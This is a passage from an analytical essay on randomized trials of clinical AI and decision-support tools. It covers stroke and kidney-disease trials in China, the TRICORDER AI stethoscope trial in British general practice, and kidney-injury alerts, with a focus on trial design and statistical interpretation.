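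With those additional wards, all the groups that receive the tool would have used it for the same length of time, so the negative weights would disappear and the estimate would be a plain average of the effects over the periods of use. Every period after the start would also allow a fair comparison between equal halves. In Pennsylvania, only three of the five periods had clinics both with and without the tool, and two of those periods compared two groups with six.

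A parallel trial is therefore the better choice when a tool's effect is likely to change with use, when outside events could disturb the results, or when the outcome takes months to appear. Much AI advice meets at least one of these conditions. The stepped wedge is better suited to a hospital that has few clusters, expects a quick and stable effect, and cannot introduce the tool in half of its wards at once.

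The ethical argument for giving everyone the tool assumes that it helps, but if researchers already knew that, they would have little reason to run the trial. If managers insist that every ward eventually get the tool, the control wards in a parallel trial can receive it as soon as the trial ends, provided that the tool worked.

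## Stroke and kidney disease in China: one decision-support trial that helped and one that did not

In the spring of 2026, researchers published two parallel cluster trials of clinical decision support in China. In one, stroke patients had fewer new strokes and heart attacks in hospitals that used the decision-support software. In the other, patients with chronic kidney disease did no better in clinics that used decision support than in clinics without it.

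The stroke trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, was large enough to measure a final outcome. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) covers 77 hospitals and 21,603 patients. All the patients had arrived at hospital within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Thirty-eight hospitals received the software and 39 continued with usual care. The main outcome was a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular causes) within three months.

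Such events happened to 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software (320 of 11,054) and 3.9% in the others (416 of 10,549). The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.93), and the raw difference is one fewer event for about every 95 patients. The reduction lasted to twelve months, when the rates were 4.0% and 5.5% and the hazard ratio was 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95).

Deaths from all causes did not clearly change, although NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) had earlier reported a reduction. It covers a conference talk in which the researchers gave six-month death rates of 2.0% with the software and 2.3% without it (hazard ratio 0.78, p = 0.007). That p-value is almost exactly what one gets by treating all the patients as independent. Zhang and colleagues later published a confidence interval for vascular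 events that is about 1.6 times as wide as independent patients would give, which implies a design effect of about 2.6. If deaths cluster within hospitals to the same degree, the interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.58 to 1.05, so the software may have had no effect on deaths.

At three months, 11.8% of patients in the hospitals with the software had died or had at least moderate disability, compared with 9.6% in the others (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.97 to 1.59), according to NeurologyLive's coverage of a 2024 presentation of the trial. One physician who rated the article by Zhang and colleagues for McMaster University's evidence service found it slightly anomalous that vascular events improved but disability did not. Part of the explanation is that disability at three months depends mostly on the first stroke, and the software was mainly meant to prevent the next one. Preventing one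 event per 100 patients could lower the disability rate by at most one percentage point. This does not explain the higher rate with the software, which may be due to chance or to those hospitals enrolling sicker patients, since staff knew their hospital's arm when they enrolled people.

### What the stroke software changed

The hospitals received both software and training for physicians, an intervention that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call "multifaceted" in *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*. In *GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, Beijing Tiantan Hospital, which led the trial, describes software that finds fresh damage on brain scans, classifies the type and mechanism of the stroke, issues alerts and recommends treatments to prevent another one. A clot that formed in the heart usually calls for a different drug from one that formed in a narrowed artery, so a better reading of the scan can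 lead to a better prescription. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* notes the physicians' training, and NeurologyLive mentions two weeks of intensive use before the hospitals enrolled any patients.

The researchers measured quality of care by the share of 13 recommended steps each patient received, counting only the steps that patient was eligible for. According to trials.co, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the steps include anti-clotting drugs within 48 hours, two such drugs within 24 hours for mild strokes, high-dose statins, a swallowing test, and anticoagulants at discharge for people with an irregular heartbeat. Hospitals with the software carried out 91.4% of the steps, compared with 89.8% in the control arm. The gain seems to have been in prescribing. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent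 vascular events* (2024), a summary of a press report, mentions increases in the use of statins, anticoagulants, and treatment with two anti-clotting drugs.

The change in care was small for a 26% reduction in events. Each patient was eligible for about 7.6 care steps, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points means about 12 extra steps per 100 patients. The same 100 patients had about one fewer vascular event. If the whole benefit came through the measured steps, every 12 extra steps prevented about one event, which is a surprisingly large effect for a list that includes swallowing tests.

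The score may miss some of what the software improved. For example, it records whether a patient received an anti-clotting drug, but not whether the doctor chose the best one for that patient's type of stroke. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. At a hazard ratio of 0.93, the weak end of the interval, it would take about 45 extra steps to prevent one event, a more plausible number. The hospitals may also have differed in ways unrelated to the software. BMJ Group reports that the researchers mention differences in care patterns and in outpatient treatment after discharge.

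The trial cannot show how much the image reading contributed, because every hospital that had it also had the recommendations, the alerts and the training. Perhaps the image reading made no difference and a plain checklist would have done as well. To find out, researchers could give all hospitals the recommendations and the training, but have software read the scans in half of them and neurologists enter the findings in the rest. Image reading can be tested separately. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a stepped-wedge trial, with 243 patients, of software that detects a blocked large artery on a scan and alerts the team by phone. The trial measured how quickly patients had the clot removed, a process outcome that needs far fewer patients than a clinical outcome does.

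A hospital can decide whether to buy the whole package without knowing which part worked. Knowing this matters more to a hospital that already has good checklists, or to anyone citing the trial as evidence that AI can read scans well enough to prevent second strokes.

### The kidney trial

*Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 30 primary care centres, with 3,390 patients, in one district of Beijing. The researchers chose the patients before randomizing the centres, so the software could not influence who entered the trial. The software appears to apply guideline rules rather than machine learning, but the question of whether clinicians act on correct advice is the same.

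The software worked inside the patient's electronic record. It showed pop-up alerts when a patient seemed to have undiagnosed kidney disease, a severe complication or an unsuitable prescription, but doctors had to click for advice on starting drugs that protect the kidneys. The 15 centres with the software recorded 735 such clicks in six months, or about eight per centre per month.

Kidney specialists visited every centre in both arms and taught the doctors how to diagnose, monitor and treat the disease. The centres' managers and physician representatives also attended a meeting on policy and treatment, organized with government support. The arms differed only in the software and the instructions for using it.

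| Share of patients | Software and training | Training only | Difference in change, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease diagnosed | 59.8% → 81.2% | 48.6% → 76.5% | −6.4 (−10.9 to −2.0) |
| Taking a RAAS inhibitor | 46.0% → 61.3% | 44.2% → 59.7% | −0.3 (−5.1 to 4.6) |
| Taking an SGLT-2 inhibitor | 15.2% → 24.3% | 13.8% → 22.1% | 0.8 (−3.0 to 4.6) |
| LDL cholesterol under control | 55.7% → 82.6% | 55.7% → 81.6% | 1.0 (−4.1 to 6.1) |
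| Blood pressure under control | 49.9% → 49.0% | 45.9% → 48.6% | −3.6 (−8.7 to 1.4) |

RAAS inhibitors are blood-pressure drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs, but both also protect the kidneys. Over six months, their use rose by nearly the same amount in both arms of the trial.

The software had no clear effect on diagnosis in either direction. Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between centres, gives an odds ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.72 to 1.14). The first row seems to show that the software made doctors worse at diagnosis, but its interval is too narrow. That interval can be reproduced by treating all patients as independent, even though the centres differed more on diagnosis than on any other measure. Zheng and colleagues had planned for an intracluster correlation of 0.02 and observed 0.096 for diagnosis. The control centres also started lower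 and had more room to improve.

Zheng and colleagues credit the software with one success, a reduction in unsuitable prescriptions. Among patients with poor kidney function, 16.3% in the software arm took metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous for them, compared with 24.2% in the control arm (p = 0.03). Fewer also took anti-inflammatory painkillers, 5.2% compared with 8.3% (p = 0.02). These figures are encouraging because doctors could see the alerts about unsuitable drugs without clicking, and in interviews they called the alerts the most useful feature. But the p-values again do not account for clustering. At the correlation of 0.02 that the researchers had planned for, the p-values rise to about 0.06 and 0.09. The article also gives no pre-trial figures for these two drugs, so the centres may have differed from the start.

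### What an active control does to the comparison

An active control is a control arm that receives a real intervention, such as training. Using one changes what a trial measures. The researchers compared software plus training with usual care in the stroke trial, but with training alone in the kidney trial.

Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors prescribe the right drug to the following shares of patients:

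| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50% | 62% |
| Software | 60% | 64% |

The software alone adds 10 points and the training alone adds 12. Together they add only 14, because both teach the same guideline and a doctor who has learned it needs fewer reminders. For the same software, a trial designed like GOLDEN BRIDGE II would measure a 14-point benefit, while one designed like the kidney trial would measure 2 points. Both figures would be correct, but a clinic that bought the software and skipped the training could expect a 10-point benefit.

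Use of RAAS inhibitors rose by 15.2 points in the software arm. If the control centres had received no training and their use of these drugs had not changed, the trial would have reported a gain of about 15 points from "decision support", even though the advice about these drugs was hardly ever opened.

An active control is therefore better for measuring what the software adds. But such a trial provides little evidence about clinics where no specialist is available to train anyone, and those clinics have the most to gain from software.

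Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training probably produced the improvement in both arms, because the improvement exceeded the trend from 2018 to 2022. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it, since every centre was trained. There is reason for caution because cholesterol control improved by about 26 points in both arms within six months, a remarkable gain for a few training sessions. Over a third of the patients followed up had no cholesterol measurement at six months, so a change in who was tested could account for some of the gain. Confirming that the training works would require a third arm of untrained centres.

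Other kidney trials fit the idea that the extra help matters. In *Effect of 2 Clinical Decision Support Strategies on Chronic Kidney Disease Outcomes*, Carroll, Pulver and colleagues (2018) tested decision support together with practice facilitation, hands-on help for clinics in changing how they work. In 30 American practices with 6,699 patients, the combination slowed the loss of kidney function. HCPLive reports on a 2024 trial that compared usual care with software for treating high blood pressure in kidney patients. Systolic pressure fell, but the share of patients with controlled blood pressure did not clearly rise.

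The stroke researchers could also have used an active control. Many of them had worked on a 2018 trial of a quality-improvement programme for Chinese stroke hospitals, according to Syfrah, another site that copies registry entries. Comparing the new software with a similar programme would have shown whether the AI adds anything to well-organized care.

### Why the results might differ

The kidney trial had more room for improvement than the stroke trial, so room for improvement does not explain why decision support helped only in the stroke trial. The control hospitals in the stroke trial already carried out 90% of the recommended steps. In the kidney trial, fewer than half of the patients took a RAAS inhibitor at the start and only 15% took an SGLT-2 inhibitor. Zheng and colleagues chose Chinese primary care because they expected a large gain there. Even after the training, about 40% of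 patients were not taking a RAAS inhibitor, though some of them would have had good reasons not to.

The kidney trial has no result on serious outcomes because the researchers decided after the six-month results not to continue as planned. The main outcome was to be hospital admissions for kidney or cardiovascular disease over three years. The researchers expected these in 35% of patients, about nine times the rate of vascular events in the stroke trial's control arm, so a moderate number of patients would have been enough. Kidney disease takes years to progress, whereas most of the stroke software's measured benefit came within three months. But a doctor can write a prescription on the day the advice appears, so slow disease can't explain why prescribing didn't change.

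The kidney trial's thirty centres were enough to rule out a large effect on prescribing, but not a small one, because centres hardly differed in their use of the two kidney drugs (the intracluster correlations were 0.003 and 0.002). The interval for RAAS inhibitors extends to a gain of 4.6 points, while the stroke software improved its care score by only 1.6 points. GOLDEN BRIDGE II could detect such a small gain because it counted some 163,000 opportunities to carry out a care step. The two trials' results on what doctors did are close to compatible, since the kidney trial would probably have missed a gain as small as the stroke software's.

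The strong control and the unopened advice remain the most convincing explanations. Doctors who had just heard from a specialist had less to learn from the software, and they had to click to see whatever advice was still new to them. Zheng and colleagues cite an American trial with a similar design, in which 57 doctors clicked 122 times in six months and monitoring of kidney disease did not improve. In another trial, doctors opened 74% of the messages, and awareness of the disease increased.

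The difference in the doctors' situations probably mattered too. A neurologist treating a new stroke expects to start several drugs within two days, while a family doctor with a few minutes per patient has to bring up a drug that has no benefit the patient will notice and may cause low blood pressure. In interviews with 32 doctors and 8 administrators, the doctors said they trusted the software but hesitated to start such treatments, especially when a kidney specialist was also seeing the patient.

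### Which result is typical

Most published trials of clinical AI are positive. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a 2024 review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, covers 54 trials found in searches up to January of that year. Forty (74%) were positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative.

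GOLDEN BRIDGE II is unusual among the positive trials, however, because it involved many hospitals and measured patients' health. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a July 2026 review, summarizes Lam and colleagues' earlier review of 39 trials. Of those trials, 77% were positive, but 59% took place at a single centre, only 33% reported how patients responded to treatment, and only 21% had a low risk of bias. In primary care, where the kidney trial took place, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (October 2026) found 11 studies of AI decision support. Eight measured effects on clinicians and five measured effects on patients.

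The share of positive trials also depends on the kind of AI. The October review of 54 trials found consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy from systems that interpret images and similar data. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support had mixed results that depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. Both Chinese trials mainly tested prediction and decision support, so the kidney trial's null result is less surprising.

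Publication bias makes the overall shares too high, by an unknown amount. Researchers are more likely to write up a success, and journals are more likely to accept it. If every successful trial is published but only half of the unsuccessful ones are, then a published success rate of 81% corresponds to a true rate of 68%, and 74% corresponds to 59%. Small trials add to the problem because they reach statistical significance only if their estimates happen to be large. Lam and colleagues considered the sample too small in 85% of their trials.

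Trial registries offer a partial check, since researchers register a trial before they know the result. *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (2025), a theoretical paper on testing AI agents, includes a small search of the American registry. It found seven randomized trials of medical AI with results, of which only three (43%) had a significant main outcome. With so few trials, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 82%, and is compatible with the figures in the reviews. A larger search should be possible, since *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified 8,532 registered trials related to AI, including planned and ongoing ones. Tracking the completed trials would show how many never have their results published.

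Counting trials as positive or neutral also exaggerates the differences between them. In RAPIDxAI, a trial of AI support for emergency patients with a suspected heart attack, the main outcome occurred in 9.4% of patients with the tool and 10.4% without it, according to the European Society of Cardiology. The American College of Cardiology (2024) reports no improvement in cardiovascular outcomes, though doctors prescribed more of the recommended drugs. The gap of one percentage point is the same as in GOLDEN BRIDGE II. Because events were more common in RAPIDxAI, the relative reduction was only about 10%, but the stroke trial's confidence interval also includes a reduction of that size. The same modest benefit could therefore have produced both results, although one trial counts as positive and the other as neutral.

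## An AI stethoscope in British general practice: when the tool is not used

Doctors in the kidney trial rarely opened the software's advice on drugs, and many British general practitioners (GPs) in the TRICORDER trial stopped using their AI tool altogether. The tool was a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity and sends them through the clinician's phone to three AI algorithms. These give a yes or no for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), for valve disease, and for a weakly pumping heart, which causes about half of all heart failure. In Britain, 70 to 80% of people with heart failure learn they have it only after an emergency hospital admission, although most have seen a GP beforehand.

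The stethoscope had done fairly well in accuracy studies. In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,050 patients attending London clinics for a heart scan. It flagged 84.8% of those with a weakly pumping heart and correctly cleared 69.5% of the others. Medical Economics' *AI-powered stethoscope enhances early heart failure detection in primary care* reports figures of 77.5% and 78.3% from a later American study. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of valve disease in which the AI stethoscope caught 92.3% of cases and an ordinary one caught 46.2%. That study had only 13 cases, and trained coordinators, not GPs, used the AI device.

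### The result across 205 practices

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomized 205 general practices, with equal probability, to receive AI stethoscopes or carry on as usual. The 96 practices that received stethoscopes had 701,933 registered patients, and the other 109 had 851,242. According to the protocol, which Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) published under nearly the same title, each practice in the first group got a stethoscope for every consulting room, one training session, and a regional guideline on what to do about a positive result. Clinicians decided when to use the stethoscope.

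The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, whether or not anyone had examined them. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the rate after 12 months in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in practices without it (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). The upper limit of that interval is a 2% increase, while the researchers had planned to detect a 27% increase, from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The device did not shift diagnosis from hospitals to the community either, and Hinze reports no significant difference for atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

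The raw counts look worse for the device. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports 1,342 new cases with it and 1,984 without it, a ratio of 0.82 after accounting for the number of registered patients. The published ratio is closer to 1, presumably because the analysis adjusts for follow-up time or for differences between practices.

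The choice of outcome made any benefit hard to see. It covered all registered patients, but clinicians carried out only 12,725 examinations with the device, so at least 98% of those patients were never examined with it. The outcome also included every type of heart failure, because GPs' records seldom specify the type, while the algorithm is designed to detect only one. The researchers could have made a benefit easier to see by counting diagnoses only among patients who consulted a GP about breathlessness or swollen legs, provided that practices in both arms recorded those symptoms equally well.

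### How use fell over the year

By the twelfth month, 40% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope entirely, according to the cardiologist John Mandrola on the podcast This Week in Cardiology (2026). Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% had stopped or used it only infrequently. Use was also very uneven. According to Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

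When the stethoscope went unused, clinicians mostly blamed the extra work it required. They had to connect it to an app on their own phone, sometimes struggled to get a clean signal, and then typed the result into the patient's record by hand. Asked what would encourage use, clinicians ranked a link to the electronic record above being paid.

The researchers had warned in their protocol that use of the device might not last, because the trial did not require it. They planned to check use after six months. If practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month, the trial's steering committee could respond with more training or a link to patients' records. But over the year the practices averaged about 11 examinations a month, more than twice what the researchers had assumed when they set the size of the trial. A few enthusiastic practices can keep an average high while many others give up,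 so the share of practices still using the device would have been a better warning sign.

### The patients whom clinicians examined

The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which compared patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. This time the device appeared to work very well. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) reports that examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure 2.33 times as often (interval 1.28 to 4.26). The ratio was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation (2.24 to 5.32) and 1.92 for valve disease (1.09 to 3.40).

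These results reached the public four months before the intention-to-treat result, although the trial had finished by then. In September 2025, Diagnostics World (2025) reported from a cardiology congress that the stethoscope had significantly increased the number of heart conditions detected.

The intention-to-treat result measures the effect of supplying the device, while the per-protocol analysis is meant to isolate the effect of examining a patient with it. But the trial randomized only the practices, and clinicians chose which patients to examine. Those patients were older, had more high blood pressure and diabetes, and often came in with symptoms of heart failure. Many of them would have received a diagnosis anyway.

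The researchers tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each patient was to be examined, based on their records. They matched examined patients to control patients with similar scores. Matching can balance age and blood pressure, but not a suspicion the doctor never wrote down. The control patients had to have seen a clinician in person at least once, but as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley notes on StatsChat, nobody had to have listened to their hearts. A 70-year-old who gets breathless on the stairs could therefore be matched with a 70-year-old who came in about a sore knee.

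The practices differ too. One that keeps using an awkward device for a year may well have a doctor with a special interest in heart disease, who would find more heart failure with any stethoscope. A single practice made nearly a fifth of the recordings, so its habits could noticeably affect the result. The researchers could also link only 49% of the examinations to a patient's record, and the rest may have differed from those they linked.

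*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a similar gap in an English trial that used machine learning to select patients for atrial fibrillation tests. Among high-risk patients, 5.63% in the screening arm and 4.93% in the control arm received a diagnosis, which is no clear difference. Among those who took the test, 9.41% received one.

### Recovering the effect on the people who were examined

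Researchers can estimate the effect of an examination without comparing examined patients with hand-picked controls. Suppose that clinicians with the device examine 30% of eligible patients, that these patients are sicker than the rest, and that examination finds 10 more cases per 1,000. The table gives diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

| | The 30% whom clinicians would examine | The other 70% | All patients |
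|---|---|---|---|
| Practices without the device | 20 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Practices with the device | 30 | 5 | 12.5 |

The device raises detection by half among the 30% of patients who are examined, from 20 to 30 per 1,000, and does nothing for the other 70%. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 0, or 3 per 1,000, which matches the difference between the two arms, 12.5 − 9.5. An analyst who ran a per-protocol analysis without matching would compare the 30 diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients with the control arm's 9.5, and conclude that the device more than triples detection. Good matching would bring the comparison group's rate closer to 20, but the analyst can't check how close.

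Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share examined gives 3/0.30 = 10, the correct answer. The calculation never needs to identify which control patients would have been examined. In general,

effect on compliers = (difference in outcome between arms) / (difference in use between arms).

Compliers are the people whose use depends on their assignment, here the patients who would be examined if their practice had the device but not otherwise. The denominator is a difference because some people in the control arm may get the tool anyway. If control practices bought their own stethoscopes and examined 10% of patients, the intention-to-treat effect would shrink to 2 per 1,000, the difference in use would be 20 points, and 2/0.20 would still give 10. (Trials with software developers can have the opposite problem from TRICORDER, since some developers refuse to work without AI.)

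The method assumes that assignment is random and that one practice's assignment does not affect patients at another. It also assumes that no patient would be examined with the device only if their practice did not receive it, which is safe to assume here. The most doubtful assumption is that assignment affects diagnoses only through the examinations. Practices with the stethoscope also received training and a guideline, which may have made clinicians more alert to heart failure in everyone. If that alone produced 1 extra diagnosis per 1,000 patients, the intention-to-treat effect in the example would be 4, and the formula would overstate the effect of the examinations, at 13.3 extra cases per 1,000.

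Even when the assumptions hold, the answer applies only to compliers. The device might find much less in the 70% whom clinicians chose not to examine with it. The division also increases the uncertainty, so an interval of 1 to 5 around the effect of 3 becomes 3.3 to 16.7 around the effect of 10.

### Could the device have doubled detection?

In TRICORDER, at most 1.8% of registered patients were compliers, so the magnification is large. Without the device, the practices that received it would have had about 1,430 diagnoses (1,342 divided by 0.94), or 2 per 1,000 patients. The intention-to-treat interval then corresponds to between 16 fewer and 2 more diagnoses per 1,000 examinations. A reduction of 16 is hard to believe, but the upper limit is informative about how many diagnoses the device could have added.

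The next table works in the other direction and shows the ratio between the two arms that the trial should have found if the device multiplied diagnoses among examined patients by 2.33 (the per-protocol estimate) or by 1.28 (the low end of its interval).

| Diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients without the device | Expected ratio if the device multiplies them by 2.33 | Expected ratio if by 1.28 |
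|---|---|---|
| 2 (the average for all patients) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The trial's interval ends at 1.02. An effect of 2.33 would only just fit within it if the examined patients had been at average risk, but they were older and sicker than average and many had symptoms. At 5 or 10 diagnoses per 1,000, an effect that large should have raised the whole arm's rate by 6 or 12%, which the interval excludes. The calculation is rough because it treats every examination as a different patient and ignores diagnoses that arrived after the trial ended. Still, it suggests that the per-protocol estimate is too high, probably because of the selection described above. A smaller benefit, such as a 28% increase, fits both analyses.

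This weakens the usual explanation of the trial's result. *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, from Imperial BRC, a research centre that supported the trial, attributes the lack of extra diagnoses mainly to GPs not using the device consistently. Low use did limit what the trial could find, but if the device had more than doubled detection in patients like these, even this much use should have produced a visible increase.

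### A good tool badly introduced, or a tool that doctors stop using

Pillay argues that the stethoscope works but the health service introduced it badly. The best evidence for this view comes from EAGLE, another cluster trial, at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. EAGLE tested an AI that reads standard electrocardiograms (ECGs), and the stethoscope in Bachtiger and colleagues' study used a version of the same algorithm. The AI ran automatically on every ECG that doctors ordered. According to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, it put its advice in the ECG report and sent weekly email reminders when a doctor had not acted on a positive result. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients (odds ratio 1.32, interval 1.01 to 1.61).

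The two trials are not fully comparable. EAGLE counted only patients who had an ECG, so the AI had examined everyone in its treatment arm, and it counted only the condition that the AI is meant to detect. Its effect would have been much harder to detect among all the patients registered at the clinics. EAGLE still shows that an algorithm of this kind can lead doctors to find more disease when using it takes no extra effort.

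The other view is that disuse is part of the stethoscope's effect. The phone app, the Bluetooth connection and the typing are all part of the product. The practices also had better conditions than a typical buyer could expect, since they had volunteered, paid nothing for the devices and received training in person. Even so, 40% of them stopped using it within a year, and a health service that bought it for every practice should probably expect at least as many to do so. The intention-to-treat result is the right one for that decision, and it gives no reason to buy. The manufacturer, Eko Health, nevertheless credits the trial's findings with informing wider use of its devices in South London, Sussex and Wales.

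Using the device more would also produce more false alarms. Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it, and the researchers advise using it only for patients with symptoms. The device may have been less accurate in practice than in the earlier studies. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's post, puts its sensitivity in the trial at only 20 to 40%, though he could not tell how the researchers had established who was ill.

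Both views can be partly right, because they concern different decisions. A buyer has to judge the stethoscope as it is, while the manufacturer can connect it to patients' records and test it again. But the connected version would be a new product, and TRICORDER cannot show that it would find more disease. Researchers could test that by giving all practices the stethoscope and randomizing which of them get the connection. To learn whether the AI helps once a doctor uses it, clinicians could examine every patient with suspicious symptoms with the stethoscope, and the app could show its prediction for a random half. The two groups would then have similarly worrying symptoms, so the researchers would not need to match patients.

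## Kidney-injury alerts in six hospitals: how a trial can reveal harm

Clinicians could choose not to use the AI stethoscope, but a pop-up alert appears whether they want it or not, so it is more likely to change what they do, for better or worse. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested such an alert in six American hospitals in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. The alert made no difference to patients overall, but in two of the hospitals more patients died when their doctors saw it.

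The alert warned of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. The software used a simple rule, not machine learning. It sent an alert when the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week.

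The trial is still relevant to AI advice because the alert was almost never false. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors. The trial therefore shows what can happen when an alert interrupts a doctor with correct information. An AI alert would reach the same doctors through the same pop-ups, probably with more false alarms.

The software randomized individual patients within each hospital. In the alert arm, the alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. Once that user agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert stopped appearing to them for 48 hours. It linked to a list of suggested tests but recommended no treatment. In the control arm, the software logged the same alerts without showing them.

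The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13). Doctors responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts, compared with 34.8% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% compared with 63.0%.

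### Deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals

Four of the hospitals trained junior doctors and two did not. The effect on deaths looked very different in the two groups.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | No alert | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
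| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | about 1.00 |

In the non-teaching hospitals, the difference amounts to one extra death for every 14 patients with the alert. This difference does not appear in the overall death rates because about 27 more patients died than expected from the control rates in the two non-teaching hospitals, and about 28 fewer died than expected in the four teaching hospitals.

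Coons (2021) reports in *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* that Wilson first suspected a mistake in the code. The team checked that nobody had swapped the labels of the two arms, and then had to decide whether the alert had caused deaths.

### The case for real harm

Alerts could harm patients in several ways. A doctor who sees a kidney warning may give too much fluid, which can overload the heart and lungs, or may feel pressed to act for fear of a lawsuit. The warning may also distract the doctor from a more urgent problem. Wilson and colleagues suggest that large teaching hospitals have systems for catching mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose, that smaller hospitals may lack.

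Both hospitals seem to have had worse results with the alert, as Wilson describes in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021), but the evidence is limited because the smaller one contributed only 211 patients. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of comparable patients at these hospitals died, the same percentage as in the control arm. The control arm's death rate was therefore probably not unusually low by chance, although the rate among patients with alerts could still have been unusually high by chance.

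The researchers tested whether fluids, drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts could explain the deaths, and none did. They also reviewed every death at the two hospitals by hand. Patients had died of common causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis, and no cause was clearly more frequent in one arm.

Wilson told Coons that the failure to find a single cause should not be surprising. If alerts had saved lives, nobody would have expected a single reason, because different patients would have benefited from different changes in care, and the same could be true of harm. This is fair, and an analysis of some 27 excess deaths could easily miss several small causes. But by this reasoning, failing to find a cause could never count against the theory that the alerts caused harm, so the evidence for it is almost entirely statistical.

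### The case for chance

Suppose an alert has no effect anywhere, and researchers test it separately in several groups of patients. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a "significant" difference that is only luck, and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all k of them find nothing is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

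1 − 0.95^k.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 18 | 60% |

With six hospitals, an alert that had no effect would appear to help or harm patients in at least one of them about a quarter of the time. Wilson and colleagues also reported results for 18 other groups, defined by age, sex, race, creatinine level and type of care. The chance of at least one such false result among 18 independent groups is about 60%, but these groups overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

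The p-value for deaths, however, was 0.003, well below the 5% threshold. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, concluded that coincidence was unlikely. By chance alone, at least one of six independent tests would produce a p-value that low only about 2% of the time. But the patients with alerts in these hospitals seem to have been somewhat sicker from the start. Adjusting for this and other initial differences lowered the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The chance of at least one p-value that low in six tests is about 10%.

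The researchers also chose the grouping after seeing the results. Before either non-teaching hospital joined, they had written into the protocol a test of whether the alert's effect varied among the six hospitals. For deaths, that test gave a p-value of 0.05, at the usual threshold. Comparing teaching with non-teaching hospitals gave 0.001, but six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and the split that best fits the data will often have a low p-value by chance. Even if the difference is real, teaching status may not be the reason, because the two non-teaching hospitals were also suburban and smaller than some of the others.

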